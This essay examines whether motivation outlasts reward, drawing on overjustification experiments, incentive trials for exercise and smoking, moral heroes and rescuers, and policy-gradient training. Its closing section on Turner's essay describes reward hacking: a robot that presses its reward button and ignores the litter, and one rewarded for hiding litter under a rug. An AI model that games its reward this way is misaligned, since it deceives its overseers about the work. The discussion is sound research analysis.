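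Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett got a clearer result in 1973. They chose 51 nursery-school children who already liked drawing with felt-tip pens, and asked each child to draw pictures. They promised some of the children a "Good Player" certificate for drawing, surprised others with the same certificate afterwards, and gave the rest nothing. A week or two later, they put the pens out during ordinary playtime. The children who had been promised a certificate spent 9% of their time drawing, compared with 17% for those given nothing and 18% for those given a surprise certificate.

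Psychologists say that the promised certificate undermined the children's "intrinsic motivation", meaning their motivation to do something because it is interesting or enjoyable. An intrinsic desire is a desire for something for its own sake. A girl who draws only because it is fun is intrinsically motivated, but if fun is the only thing she wants for its own sake, she has no intrinsic desire to draw.

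The children also differ from the pianist, who may have started to play for praise. They liked drawing before anyone offered them a certificate, so the experiment tests whether an existing desire persists after a reward is introduced and then withdrawn, not whether a desire can outlast the reward that produced it.

### Why a prize might make drawing less attractive

Lepper and his colleagues thought that people work out why they do things partly by watching themselves. A child who has drawn to get a certificate may conclude that the point of drawing is to get one. Psychologists call this overjustification, because the certificate added a reason to draw when the child already had a good enough one.

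Deci's explanation, which he and Richard Ryan developed into cognitive evaluation theory, is that people need to feel competent and to feel that their actions are their own. A reward reduces someone's interest if it makes her feel controlled by another person, and increases it if it makes her feel that she is good at what she is doing. The theory predicts that money will usually reduce interest and praise will usually increase it. In another of Deci's 1971 experiments, students who were told that they were doing very well stayed interested in the puzzles, while students who were told nothing became less interested.

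Other experiments count against two simpler explanations a behaviourist could give, that the paid students were tired of the puzzles or that they were disappointed to be working for nothing. Later experiments with children found that prizes reduced their interest by about as much a week or more later as immediately afterwards, and boredom from one session should have worn off by then. Disappointment might last longer, but it does not explain why the tone of praise matters. In five experiments that compared two ways of praising people, praise that told them how well they had done increased their interest, while praise that pressured them reduced it, a difference that cognitive evaluation theory explains better than its rivals do.

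It also seems to apply to helping. Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello gave some 20-month-old children a cube that worked a jingling toy each time they helped an adult. Later, these children helped less than children whom the adult had thanked or whose help the adult had ignored. This is evidence against the suspicion that the toddlers who picked up clothespins helped only because adults had rewarded them in the past. If rewards alone had produced their helping, it would be odd for another reward to weaken it. But a reward that a child expects may affect helping differently from past smiles from adults.

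### The dispute over the evidence

In 1994 Judy Cameron and David Pierce pooled the results of the experiments and concluded that, overall, rewards do not reduce intrinsic motivation. They wrote that teachers had no reason to resist using them. Deci, Koestner and Ryan (2001), in *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education*, summarise their own analysis of 128 experiments, which reached the opposite conclusion.

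Deci and his colleagues criticized Cameron and Pierce's earlier analysis for including some measurements taken while people could still earn the reward, and for discarding about 20% of the results as outliers, compared with 4% in the new analysis. They also objected that it combined interesting tasks with dull ones. This matters a great deal because people have little interest in dull tasks to begin with, so a reward can't reduce it much.

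Both sides measured the effect of a reward as the difference between the rewarded and unrewarded groups, divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much people within a group vary:

d = (rewarded mean − unrewarded mean) / standard deviation

If the effect size (d) is −0.40 and people's times follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of unrewarded people spend longer on the task than the average rewarded person. In 11 experiments that included both interesting and dull tasks, tangible rewards such as money and prizes had an effect of −0.68 on the time people later chose to spend on the interesting tasks. The effect was +0.18 for the dull tasks, which could have been due to chance.

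Lehtivuori (2023), in *When Do Extrinsic Rewards Undermine Intrinsic Motivation?*, pooled 142 laboratory experiments using much the same procedure as Deci and his colleagues. The two analyses agree closely about what people do in their free time once the reward has stopped:

| Type of reward | Deci and colleagues | Lehtivuori |
|---|---|---|
| Praise | +0.33 | +0.33 |
| Unexpected prize or payment | +0.01 | −0.04 |
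| Reward that does not depend on doing the task | −0.14 | +0.10 |
| Reward for working on the task | −0.40 | −0.42 |
| Reward for finishing the task | −0.44 | −0.48 |
| Reward for doing the task well | −0.28 | −0.24 |

The effects in the second and third rows are not statistically significant. Praise worked much better on college students than on children, and tangible rewards did more harm to children.

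Lehtivuori used only published experiments, and journals are less likely to publish experiments that find nothing, so the true effects may be smaller. When Cameron's group later separated interesting tasks from dull ones, it also found that people lost interest after expected tangible rewards that had little to do with how well they performed. The remaining dispute is about rewards for doing well, which Cameron's group considers harmless or even helpful.

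Deci and his colleagues warn most strongly against schemes that give the best performers the most and others less or nothing. In six experiments of this kind, the effect was −0.88, the largest in their analysis. However, people who got less than the full reward also learned that they had done badly, while the comparison groups heard nothing about their performance. In three experiments where the comparison groups were also told they had done badly, the reward made no significant difference. This suggests that much of the effect came from people learning that they had done badly, though three experiments are not many.

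Rewards also change people's behaviour more than what they say about the task. In Deci and colleagues' analysis, tangible rewards had an effect of −0.34 on how much people did the task in their free time, but only −0.07 on how interesting they said it was. Lehtivuori found the same general pattern, and rewards for doing well even slightly increased people's reported interest.

One possible explanation is that people still like the task but no longer want to do it as much, which would be roughly the reverse of what Robinson and Berridge think happens in addiction. A brain-scanning experiment by Kou Murayama and his colleagues fits this explanation. Volunteers played an enjoyable stopwatch game, and half of them expected money for each success. After the money stopped, those volunteers played less in their free time than volunteers who had received a surprise payment, and they had less activity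 in the striatum and midbrain, regions involved in reward. But activity there is not a direct measure of wanting, and a brief rating of how interesting a puzzle is may be too crude to detect a loss of pleasure.

The effect may not be universal, even on tasks people like. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity*, a 2026 paper on treatment for autism and related conditions, cites a review of 65 data sets from people with intellectual and developmental disabilities in which rewards had, on average, no effect after they stopped. Most of the laboratory experiments also used simple tasks, such as puzzles and drawing, that people have no reason to do except enjoyment.

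### Payment for exercise

People have plenty of reasons to exercise besides money. In a 2009 study, the economists Gary Charness and Uri Gneezy offered students $25 to go to a gym once, and some of them another $100 to go eight more times in the next four weeks. After the payments stopped, the students who had earned the $100 went more often than the others. All the increase came from students who had not gone regularly before the study.

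Later trials found less lasting change. Dan Acland and Matthew Levy used a similar scheme and also found that students went to the gym more often after the payments ended, but much of the increase disappeared after the winter break. Heather Royer, Mark Stehr and Justin Sydnor paid employees of a large American company to use its gym for four weeks, and found that payment alone had only a small lasting effect.

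The largest trial, which Katherine Milkman and her colleagues published in 2021, involved 61,293 members of an American gym chain. It tested 54 four-week programmes that used small rewards, reminders and other kinds of encouragement. About 45% of the programmes increased weekly visits while they were running, by 9% to 27%. The most successful offered a small bonus to people who came back after missing a planned workout. Only 8% of the programmes had a detectable effect after the four weeks ended.

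The other programmes may still have had small lasting effects, which are hard to detect in any one programme. When Milkman and her colleagues looked together at all the programmes that had initially worked, they found that some of the increase in gym visits had lasted. Still, four weeks of encouragement evidently does not turn most people into regular gym-goers.

### Payment for giving up smoking

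The results for smoking are better. In 2009 Kevin Volpp and his colleagues reported a trial with 878 employees of an American company. All received information about stop-smoking programmes. Half could also earn $100 for completing a programme, $250 for stopping smoking within six months and $400 for staying off cigarettes for another six months, with laboratory tests to confirm that they had stopped.

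| | Offered payment | Not offered payment | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the last payment was due | 14.7% had stopped | 5.0% had stopped | 9.7 points |
| Six months later | 9.4% had stopped | 3.6% had stopped | 5.8 points |

About 60% of the effect remained six months after the payments ended. More than a third of the people in the paid group who had quit smoking were smoking again, but so were more than a quarter of those who had quit in the other group.

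For some time this trial looked like an exception. *When Do Financial Incentives Reduce Intrinsic Motivation?* (Promberger and Marteau, 2013) describes a 2011 review of 19 studies by Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. The review found that payments helped people stop smoking while the payments lasted but generally made no difference afterwards. Researchers have since run many more trials, and Cochrane's 2025 update found that people offered incentives were about one and a half times as likely as others to be off cigarettes after six months or more, roughly 10 in 100 compared with 7 in 100. The ratio was much the same when Cochrane left out the trials that were still offering payment at the last check.

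Payments for losing weight have been less successful. A review of nine trials found that people who had been paid had lost no more weight at follow-up than people who had not. But Promberger and Marteau found hardly any evidence that payment left people less healthy than they would have been without it, although the experiments on puzzles and drawing might suggest that it would.

### Why some people do less afterwards and others do more

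Much of the difference probably comes from what people were doing before they were offered a reward. Lepper and his colleagues picked children who loved drawing, so the certificate had much more room to reduce their interest than to increase it. Health programmes pay people to do things they rarely do. Promberger and Marteau argue that such people have little motivation to lose, although they note that people can enjoy running and still seldom do it.

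People may also draw conclusions from the offer of a reward. In an experiment by Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, several day-care centres began to fine parents who collected their children late. More parents came late, and they kept doing so after the centres dropped the fine. The parents may have seen the fine as the price of an extra service and stopped thinking of lateness as an imposition on the staff. If so, cancelling the fine did not bring back their old reason to be on time. A smoker whose employer pays her to quit is less likely to react this way, because quitting benefits her and she probably already wanted to do it.

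Charness and Gneezy thought that their students had formed a habit. Economists often use the word for any case in which doing something more now makes a person do it more later. Eight visits are probably too few to form a habit in the experimental psychologists' sense, and going to a gym takes some planning. The loss of progress over the winter break fits a habit that depended on the students' weekly routine, but it fits other explanations equally well, such as students getting out of shape or losing touch with the friends they used to go with.

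A temporary payment can also get people to try something they turn out to like. Lucy Cooke and her colleagues had children repeatedly taste a vegetable, and rewarded some of them with stickers. Up to three months later, the children who had received stickers were eating more of the vegetable than any other group. They also liked it more than children who had not taken part in the tastings did, but no more than children who had tasted it without any reward. So the tasting seems to have made them like the vegetable, and the stickers did not reduce this effect.

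If exercise works in the same way, a student who keeps going to the gym has replaced one reward with another, like Allport's musician. She was paid to go, and now she goes because she enjoys it, sleeps better or likes how she looks. None of these trials followed people who kept exercising after they no longer enjoyed it or expected any benefit from it, so researchers can't tell from them whether she needs these new rewards.

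The first weeks without cigarettes are usually the hardest for smokers who quit, and a payment can help someone get through them. After that, she may have less to resist and so need less reason to stay off cigarettes. Many smokers also intend to quit before anyone pays them, so the money may have helped her act on a desire she already had without giving her a new one.

The other two checks on the removal test raise fewer problems here. Nearly everyone in these studies knew the payments had stopped, although Ryan and colleagues point out that Deci's students, left alone in the middle of an experiment, may still have felt they ought to perform. Time is a bigger problem for the gym trials, because an increase that lasts seven weeks may be gone after a holiday. The smoking trials followed people longer, but in Volpp's trial people in both groups were still relapsing between the last two follow-ups.

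Royer and her colleagues found one way to make the effect of payment last longer. When the four weeks of payment ended, they offered some of the employees the chance to pledge their own money, which they would lose if they stopped using the gym. Few accepted, but several years later the group offered this choice was still exercising more than the unpaid employees. The threat of losing money was itself an incentive, but the pledges had expired long before the researchers last checked, so by then the group was exercising without either the payment or the threat.

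## Moral heroism: persisting when the cost exceeds the reward

A smoker whose employer pays her to quit is healthier if she stays off cigarettes after the money stops. Mill's moral hero may end up much worse off for what he does, and the satisfaction of doing right falls far short of making up for it. His persistence is therefore harder to explain on the view that people persist only while doing so brings them pleasure or relief.

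### Aristotle, Kant and Urmson on costly virtue

Aristotle thought that a good person enjoys acting well, and that nobody would call a man generous if he did not enjoy giving. Courage is hard to fit with this view because brave acts often hurt. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he compares the brave man to a boxer, who wants the crown and the honours but takes so many blows that nothing about the fight seems pleasant. The brave man likewise faces wounds and death because it is noble to do so or base not to. His virtue makes this harder, since the happier his life is, the more he loses by dying. Aristotle concludes that exercising a virtue is not always pleasant, "except in so far as it reaches its end". He adds that the best soldiers may be less brave men who have nothing else to live for.

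Aristotle's brave man therefore has something pleasant in view, however small. Later in the same work, Aristotle suggests that a good man would prefer a short period of intense pleasure to a long one of mild enjoyment, and that people who die for others perhaps achieve this. A hedonist could accept that. But Aristotle does not think the brave man acts in order to feel better, and he considers a man who dies to escape poverty, love or pain a coward.

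In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant imagines a philanthropist who no longer takes any pleasure in helping others, because his own grief has extinguished his sympathy for them. He tears himself out of this numbness and helps them anyway because it is his duty, and Kant says that his helping now has genuine moral worth for the first time.

Kant's example of the grieving philanthropist is an imagined removal test, and Kant stipulates the result. He thought no one could confirm such a result in real life, because even people who can find no motive but duty can never be certain that hidden self-love was not the real cause. On the action-based definition, the philanthropist still desires to help, though Kant would say that he has no inclination to.

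"Saints and Heroes" (1958), by the British philosopher J. O. Urmson, began the modern secular debate about supererogation, or acts "beyond the call of duty" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Its examples include a soldier who throws himself on a live grenade to save his comrades and a doctor who volunteers to work in a plague-ridden city. Nobody could have reproached either for holding back. Urmson also noticed that some people do frightening things through unusual self-control and others without any struggle. Kant's philanthropist belongs with those who need self-control.

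If Urmson is right, the other soldiers who held back have nothing to be ashamed of, which makes it harder to accept the hedonist's explanation that this soldier was escaping shame or guilt. The hedonist has to suppose that he would have felt far worse than they did, presumably because he held himself to a higher standard. Pybus, in *Saints and Heroes* (1982), denies that any acts go beyond duty. If she is right, the soldier's guilt is easier to understand.

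### Rescues that take seconds

The Carnegie Hero Fund Commission gives medals to civilians in the United States and Canada who risk their lives to an extraordinary degree for someone whose safety is not their responsibility. *Risking Your Life without a Second Thought* (Rand and Epstein, 2014) collected press interviews in which 51 recipients explained their decision. About 300 people recruited online rated these statements and comparison statements from 1 (intuitive and fast) to 7 (reasoned and slow). Rand and Epstein also used a computer program to search the statements for words that suggest self-restraint.

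| Who made the statements | Number | Average rating | With words of restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medal recipients | 51 | 2.61 | 13.5% |
| People describing a time when intuition served them well | 25 | 2.84 | 8% |
| People describing a time when careful thought served them well | 25 | 6.23 | 40% |

One recipient, a student who rescued a 69-year-old from a car in a flash flood, said, "I'm thankful I was able to act and not think about it." Lack of time does not explain the pattern. Another group of raters estimated that 36 of the 51 rescuers had at least a minute to act before it was too late, and those 36 rescuers' statements were still far more intuitive than the careful ones.

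If the recipients described themselves accurately, most of them did not weigh a clear conscience against the danger. That is evidence against a hedonism of conscious calculation, but not against Stich's suggestion that people may seek relief because of an assumption they cannot detect in themselves. Rand and Epstein suggest that helping friends and colleagues in everyday life usually benefits the helper, so people come to help automatically, and then do so even when it may kill them. On this account, reward trained the response, and the rescuer still gives it when the reward is missing. The response is not a habit in the experimental psychologist's sense, however. One recipient, aged 70, climbed into a burning vehicle to get a woman out, and he had presumably not practised that movement.

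The recipients may not have described themselves accurately. Rand and Epstein acknowledge that strong emotion can distort memory, that only some recipients gave interviews, and that what people say about their thinking may differ from what they thought. Modesty could also lead a rescuer to say that he just acted. Recipients who died in the attempt could not be interviewed. According to *Psychopathy to Altruism*, a review of research on selfish and selfless behaviour, they made up 12 of the 94 medal recipients in 2016.

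People who help in less dangerous emergencies give more varied accounts. *Experiences and perceptions of lay bystanders responding to out-of-hospital cardiac arrest*, a 2026 review of interview studies, reports that some responders described an automatic reaction, while others described empathy or a sense of obligation. In *Factors influencing the performance of cardiopulmonary resuscitation by lay rescuers*, a 2025 interview study, one participant looked forward to feeling "accomplished" and would have been especially keen to revive the richest man in China because of the money.

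An act that takes no thought at the time can also carry out an intention formed years earlier. *Situational awareness and situational heroism* discusses two men, Gallant and Frost, who confronted the attacker at London Bridge in 2019. Gallant called his actions there "more instinctive and selfless" than an attack he had committed years before. Frost said that while growing up in South Africa, he had taught himself to "override" his fear when someone else was in need. If so, his quick reaction followed from that earlier intention and was much closer to Mill's purpose than to a reflex.

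### Kidney donors

People who give a kidney to a stranger go through months of medical tests, during which they can change their minds. Georgetown University's *Brain Structure of Kidney Donors May Make Them More Altruistic* describes a 2014 study in which the psychologist Abigail Marsh and her colleagues scanned 19 such donors and 20 people who had never donated an organ. The donors' right amygdala, a brain region involved in emotion, was larger on average and responded more to frightened faces. The donors were also relatively better at recognising fear.

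Marsh's group later studied a wider range of altruists in *Unselfish traits and social decision-making patterns* (Rhoads, Vekaria and colleagues, 2023), which compared 347 of them with 207 controls. The altruists included 132 people who had given a kidney to a stranger, 27 Carnegie medal recipients and 53 humanitarian aid workers. The others had given a kidney to a particular person, or donated bone marrow or part of their liver. Five of the six groups scored higher than the controls on honesty-humility, a trait that includes reluctance to gain at other people's expense. The exception was the liver donors, of whom there were only 12.

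Some of these people also chose between keeping money and giving it to others at various social distances, from the person closest to them (N = 1) to a bare acquaintance (N = 100). The amount v that people will give up usually falls with distance according to the formula

v = V₀ / (1 + kN)

where V₀ is the starting amount and k measures how steeply generosity declines. If V₀ is $80, someone with a k of 0.05 will give up about $13 for the hundredth person, while someone with a k of 0.01 will give up $40. Both groups of kidney donors, the liver donors and the aid workers had a lower k than the controls. The medal recipients and marrow donors did not differ reliably from the controls.

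The donors might have a strong selfish impulse and overcome it, as Kant's philanthropist overcomes his numbness. *Neural responses underlying extraordinary altruists' generosity for socially distant others* (Rhoads, O'Connell and colleagues, 2023) tested this by scanning 77 altruists and controls while they made such choices. The study found no sign that the altruists were trying to overcome selfishness. The two groups differed in brain regions that represent how much the person choosing values other people's welfare. If this is right, the donors are more like Urmson's effortless heroes, and their giving is not a case of will acting without desire.

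People who give a kidney to a stranger also seem to be more generous in other ways. *Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2026) compared 65 people who had given an organ to a stranger with 176 similar people who had not. The donors reported giving 10.5% of their income to charity, compared with 3.7% for the others, and spending more than twice as much time volunteering. They also reported more concern for people in need, although self-reported empathy did not distinguish the altruists in the larger study by Rhoads, Vekaria and their colleagues. In *Mapping the moral architecture of effective and extraordinary altruism* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2025), the same donors agreed more strongly than the controls that one should help whoever needs it most, regardless of personal ties. Such a principle could keep someone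 helping when sympathy fails, but nobody has tested this.

All these researchers met the donors after the operation, and donating may have changed how the donors see themselves. Harold Mintz, who took part in the 2014 study, gave his kidney in 2000. He traces the decision partly to Valentine's Day 1988, when he met a couple in a shopping mall who were seeking a bone marrow donor for their daughter. His account may well be true, but donating gave him a reason to look back for such moments, and someone who met the same couple and never donated anything would have less reason to remember them.

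Rhoads and colleagues doubt that the donors' scores merely reflect a new self-image, since altruists usually insist that they are ordinary. They say researchers would have to test hundreds of thousands or even millions of people and follow them for ten years or more to establish that the traits came before the donations.

### Years of persistence

*Virtue and Heroism* (Annas, 2015) includes among its examples of heroes a soldier who throws himself on a grenade and the inhabitants of Le Chambon, a French town that sheltered Jews during the German occupation. The soldier acts only once, so even if he makes a great sacrifice, his act cannot show whether a motive lasts after its reward has gone. The people of Le Chambon had to keep sheltering Jews day after day, and could have stopped at any time.

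The largest study of such people is *The Altruistic Personality* (Oliner and Oliner, 1988). Oliner and Oliner interviewed 406 people who had rescued Jews in Nazi-occupied Europe, all authenticated by Yad Vashem, the Holocaust memorial authority in Jerusalem, and compared them with 126 non-rescuers of similar age, sex, education and wartime location. The rescuers stood out for their empathy and sense of connection to other people. Oliner and Oliner called the underlying trait extensivity, a readiness to take on commitments and responsibilities towards a wide range of people.

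They classified 37% of the rescuers as first moved to help by empathy, 11% by principle, and 52% by the expectations of a group or authority the rescuers respected, such as a church or a resistance network. A hedonist can say that this 52% wanted approval, but secrecy limited how many people could approve, and a priest's approval is a small reward for years of danger.

The Oliners interviewed rescuers about forty years after the war. Rescuers who had since been thanked and honoured may have forgotten how often they wished the people they hid would leave, and they may have become compassionate partly through hiding them. Midlarsky (2005), who also measured rescuers' personalities long after the war, notes that only about half of 1% of people under Nazi occupation took part in rescue, and that some apparently did it for money. Yad Vashem does not honour people who helped for payment, so the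 Oliners' sample largely excluded them.

The study's worst gap on persistence is that it probably misses people who gave up. A woman who hid a family for two months and then turned them out would be unlikely to appear on a list of rescuers. The study therefore shows that some people persisted for a long time, but not how often people stop when their sympathy or satisfaction runs out.

For *Some Do Care* (1992), the psychologists Anne Colby and William Damon interviewed 23 Americans chosen for their persistence, using a definition of a moral exemplar that ethicists, theologians and other experts had helped them develop. Many of the exemplars had spent decades working against poverty or for civil rights. They were very certain about what they had to do, and most denied that it took courage. They also saw little conflict between their moral aims and their own interests. The study had no comparison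 group, so it cannot show that these features set the exemplars apart from other people or helped them to persist.

The exemplars were also mostly cheerful, and took joy in work for which they had given up money, comfort or safety. This makes them poor examples of Mill's hero. They had sacrificed a lot by most people's standards, but they still enjoyed the work, and Garson can say that this pleasure sustained their desires.

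### Testing the warm glow

The economist James Andreoni called the good feeling people get from helping "warm glow". *Warming up cool cooperators* (Ferguson, Lawrence and colleagues, 2023) explains that, in his terms, someone who gives only for this feeling acts from warm glow, someone who gives only to benefit the recipient is a pure altruist, and someone who gives for both reasons is an impure altruist.

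People do feel a warm glow from helping others, and it starts early. *Toddlers Are Happier Giving to Others Than to Themselves*, a 2026 study of 134 children under two, found that they looked happier after giving a treat to a puppet than after taking one themselves. The glow also seems to keep people helping. Ferguson and colleagues studied blood donors, who spend time and risk fainting to help strangers, and found that those who felt more of a glow were more likely to book another appointment. The researchers had expected the glow to fade between donations, but found that some donors felt less of it than others from the start. These findings fit reinforcement hedonism well.

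Giving blood costs an hour or so. Einolf (2010) thinks that an emotional reward may be enough to motivate help that takes little effort or risk, but seems inadequate to explain why people risk their lives. Some arithmetic shows how large the reward would have to be. Let p be the chance of dying in a rescue, L the pleasure the rescuer can expect from the rest of her life, G the glow if she survives, and S the shame she avoids by trying. Someone who cared only about her own pleasure and pain would attempt the rescue if

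(1 − p)G + S > pL

About one in eight of the 2016 medal recipients died. For a rescuer with forty good years ahead of her, the glow and the avoided shame would together have to be worth between five and six years of life to outweigh that risk. That is a lot, but it is possible because guilt can last for decades. If death is certain, the rescuer won't live to feel the glow, so the soldier on the grenade would have to expect a life of shame to be worse than death.

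There is little sign that costly helpers are especially anxious to escape their own distress. In the study by Rhoads and colleagues, the medal recipients, aid workers and both groups of kidney donors reported less personal distress in emergencies than the controls did. FeldmanHall, Dalgleish and colleagues (2015) found in *Empathic concern drives costly altruism* that people's costly helping was related to their concern for others and not to their tendency to become distressed. In *Psychological barriers to bystander AED use*, a 2026 study, people prone to personal distress were less willing to use a defibrillator on a stranger, though the study measured only stated willingness. These results fit Batson's finding that many distressed people leave if they can. However, panicking in an emergency is different from feeling guilty afterwards, and none of these studies measured how guilty people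 expected to feel.

Enduring lasting misery for a cause is a better test of persistence than dying for it. Someone hiding a family in her attic is afraid every day, and could end the fear by telling them to go. Suppose that after a year she still hides them but no longer gets any satisfaction from it. The hedonist will say that she continues to avoid guilt, and may be right. To rule this out, researchers would have to find a rescuer who expected neither satisfaction from continuing nor guilt from stopping, and who continued anyway. A depressed rescuer would not settle the question, because depression often dulls pleasure while worsening guilt.

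The studies of rescuers, exemplars and donors make it hard to believe that everyone pursues the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. But they do not refute reinforcement hedonism, because none of them identified a person whose goal persisted after the reward for acting had ceased.

### The hero and the addict

Mill explained the hero and the person with a harmful habit in the same way. Both keep going even though they lose more than their pleasure makes up for, and both may say that they had no choice. We also cannot tell them apart by how much pleasure they still get, because a long-term drinker may enjoy drinking more than a frightened rescuer enjoys the rescue.

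Mill answered that the hero acts on an intention he also holds at other times, while the drinker may not. On a calm morning, the drinker wishes he would not drink that night. The rescuer may be terrified while soldiers search the street, but once they have gone she still intends to hide the family.

The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt examined which desires people want to have. In "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), he describes an unwilling addict, who wants the drug and also wants not to take it. The addict wants to act on the second desire, and when he takes the drug anyway, he feels that a force other than his own will has moved him. Frankfurt's willing addict has the same craving but is glad of it, and if it began to fade, he would do what he could to restore it.

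The unwilling addict is clearly different from the hero. Given a pill that would end his craving, he would take it, whereas a rescuer who was offered a pill to stop her caring about the family in the attic would presumably refuse, even on a night when she longed to be rid of them. The willing addict is a more difficult case, because he would refuse the pill too. What separates him from the hero is whether his approval makes any difference to what he does:

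| | If the motive began to fade | If he or she decided the act was not worth doing |
|---|---|---|
| Unwilling addict | Would be relieved | Has already decided this, and usually carries on |
| Willing addict | Would try to restore it | Would become an unwilling addict, and probably carry on |
| Hero | Would try to restore it | Would stop |

The rescuer would stop hiding the family if they reached safety, or if she learned that her house was the first place the police would look. The willing addict approves of taking the drug, but he would take it even if he didn't approve.

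Not every hero fits the last row. Frost said that his trained response to people in danger had sometimes got him into trouble, so it may occasionally have made him act when, on reflection, he would not have. Some heroes may also be unable to stop. Frankfurt later wrote about people like Martin Luther, who is supposed to have said that he could do no other. Frankfurt thought that what such a person cares about makes him unable to bring himself to act differently, and that he does not want to be able to. So being unable to stop does not by itself make someone like the unwilling addict, whose inability defeats what he cares about.

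Mill's test and Frankfurt's can also disagree. Suppose a father who once nearly drowned promises his children that he will never again go into the sea to rescue a stranger. A year later he sees a girl in trouble and goes in before he remembers the promise. He resembles the drinker by Mill's test, because he has acted against his deliberate preference, but he may not by Frankfurt's if he is glad, as he swims, to be the kind of man who goes in.

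Neither test explains why people admire him. Mill says the will works the same way in anyone who consistently pursues a settled end as it does in a person of confirmed virtue. A miser who goes hungry to add to his gold, and is glad that he loves it so much, passes both tests. The miser differs from the woman with a family in her attic in what he goes hungry for.

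## Whether a trained machine's goal outlasts its reward

Developers can be sure that a machine's reward has gone, because their own software computes it and they can set it to zero, whereas nobody could be sure that a wartime rescuer had lost every satisfaction in what she was doing. This makes the removal test easy to run on a machine, but the result is harder to interpret because some common training methods leave behaviour in place when the reward stops, whether or not the system has a goal.

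### How reward changes a policy

In reinforcement learning, or training by reward, the reward goes to the algorithm that adjusts the system's policy. The system may never receive the reward as an input, and nothing in the procedure requires the system to want or enjoy it. *Physics of RL*, an essay on how patterns of reasoning spread during training, points out that a model can earn high reward without representing the concept of reward. In the extreme case, it would memorise a table of good actions for every training environment.

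Suppose a system can go left or right. It has a score for each direction, and the gap between the two scores determines the probability p that it goes left. Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, analyse policy gradient methods, a widely used family of training algorithms. On average, these methods change the score of each option in proportion to its probability times its advantage, which is how far its reward exceeds the average reward under the current policy. If left pays L and right pays R, the average is pL + (1 − p)R, so the advantage of going left is (1 − p)(L − R). Therefore:

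expected change in the score for left ∝ p(1 − p)(L − R)

The score for right changes by the same amount in the opposite direction.

Suppose developers train a system with a reward of 1 for going left and 0 for going right until it goes left 99% of the time. They then set both rewards to zero and keep training. Because the two rewards are now equal, the expected change in the policy is zero, and the system has no tendency to stop going left. Chance may move the policy a little, but there is no extinction of the kind psychologists see in rats.

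This remains true even if the algorithm compares each reward with a prediction that is still 1, so that every reward falls short. The system goes left 99 times out of 100, and each time the shortfall lowers the score for left by 0.01 units. The one time it goes right, the shortfall raises the score for left by 0.99 units. On average, the two effects cancel out.

If the developers swap the rewards instead, the system relearns slowly, because it hardly ever goes right and so rarely gets the reward that would change its policy. At p = 0.99, p(1 − p) is 0.0099, compared with 0.25 at p = 0.5, so relearning starts about 25 times more slowly than it would in an undecided system. With a learning rate of 0.1, the system needs about 540 average updates to get back to even odds. It would need about 67 if it started at 90%, and about 5,070 if it started at 99.9%.

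A system with more than two options can take even longer to abandon an inferior one. Mei and Osband simulated a choice between options worth 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, which the system initially chose with probabilities of 1%, 5% and 94%. Standard training drew the system towards an inferior option, which it took more than 7,000 updates to escape. With a modified algorithm that gives more weight to unlikely actions that turn out well, the system escaped much faster from the same starting point. So a machine's persistence can depend on the algorithm training it as well as on what it has learned to pursue.

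A system that learns values behaves more like a rat. It estimates the reward for each action and updates that estimate by the simple form of the Rescorla–Wagner rule. If both rewards drop to zero, its estimate for left falls towards zero and its preference disappears. If the rewards are swapped, frequent visits to the left speed up the unlearning, because each one lowers the estimate. With a learning rate of 0.1, and one visit to the right to discover the new reward, the estimate for left falls below the estimate for right after 22 visits to the left.

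Other systems can switch without further training. Suppose developers give a network its own recent actions and rewards as inputs, train it to choose between left and right in a task where the better side changes from time to time, and then freeze its weights. Say the better side gives a reward 80% of the time and the other side 20%, and there is a 5% chance that the sides have just changed. Each failure to get a reward multiplies the odds of a change by four, so three failures in a row raise the odds from 1:19 to 64:19. A well-trained network should switch at about that point, even with its weights frozen. Going left was never its goal in the way it might have been for a system that keeps going left without reward.

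Training can also move a policy without any difference in reward. Developers often add a bonus for unpredictability, so that the system keeps trying different actions. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, derive an update with such a bonus. For the choice between left and right, it takes this form, where z is the score for left minus the score for right and τ is the strength of the bonus:

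expected change ∝ p(1 − p)(L − R − τz)

If both rewards are zero, the bonus pulls z towards zero and p towards 50%. An observer would see the preference fade as if by extinction, but the bonus would be causing this, not the missing reward. Penalties for departing from an earlier version of the system can also change its policy. An experimenter who sets the rewards to zero therefore has to know what else in the algorithm can change the policy.

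### Turner's claim about what trained systems pursue

Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* is about policy gradient methods. Turner calls a system a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task to completing the task without the reward. A robot trained to put litter in a bin would be a reward optimiser if it ignored the litter and pressed the button that delivers its reward. Turner argued that training would not generally produce such a robot, because training strengthens the routines already at work when the reward arrives, and those deal with litter. Training could strengthen a routine for seeking reward only if that routine already influenced what the robot did.

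Turner disputed the claim that training must produce reward optimisers because it selects systems that get high reward. He argued that training selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies the reward. If the goal is the only red object in the training environment, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but few people have that as their main aim. Turner added that a clever robot that cared about picking up litter would have a reason to avoid the reward button, since pressing it would train the robot to press buttons instead.

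Turner thought that people do care about reward. He expected most people to choose the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure, unless they were very hungry. This prediction is more hedonistic than Nozick's about the experience machine, though giving up a slice of pizza is much easier than giving up one's whole life.

One objection is that a system that understands its training can work out which actions will earn reward. Suppose a supervisor sometimes rewards the robot for a floor that only looks clean because the litter is under a rug. A robot that aims at reward will then score higher than one that aims at a clean floor, so training will tend to favour the robot that aims at reward. Turner's argument is strongest where the robot is rewarded almost exactly when it completes the task. In practice, rewards do sometimes fail to match task completion,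 because people who write reward functions make mistakes.

Other critics point to systems that plainly pursue reward. The game-playing program AlphaZero searches for the moves most likely to lead to a win, and its training rewards winning. The network that switches sides after three failures also follows the reward, although the algorithm that trained it need not have done any planning. These examples show that knowing which algorithm trained a system is not enough to rule out that it pursues reward, though they do not show that most trained systems do.

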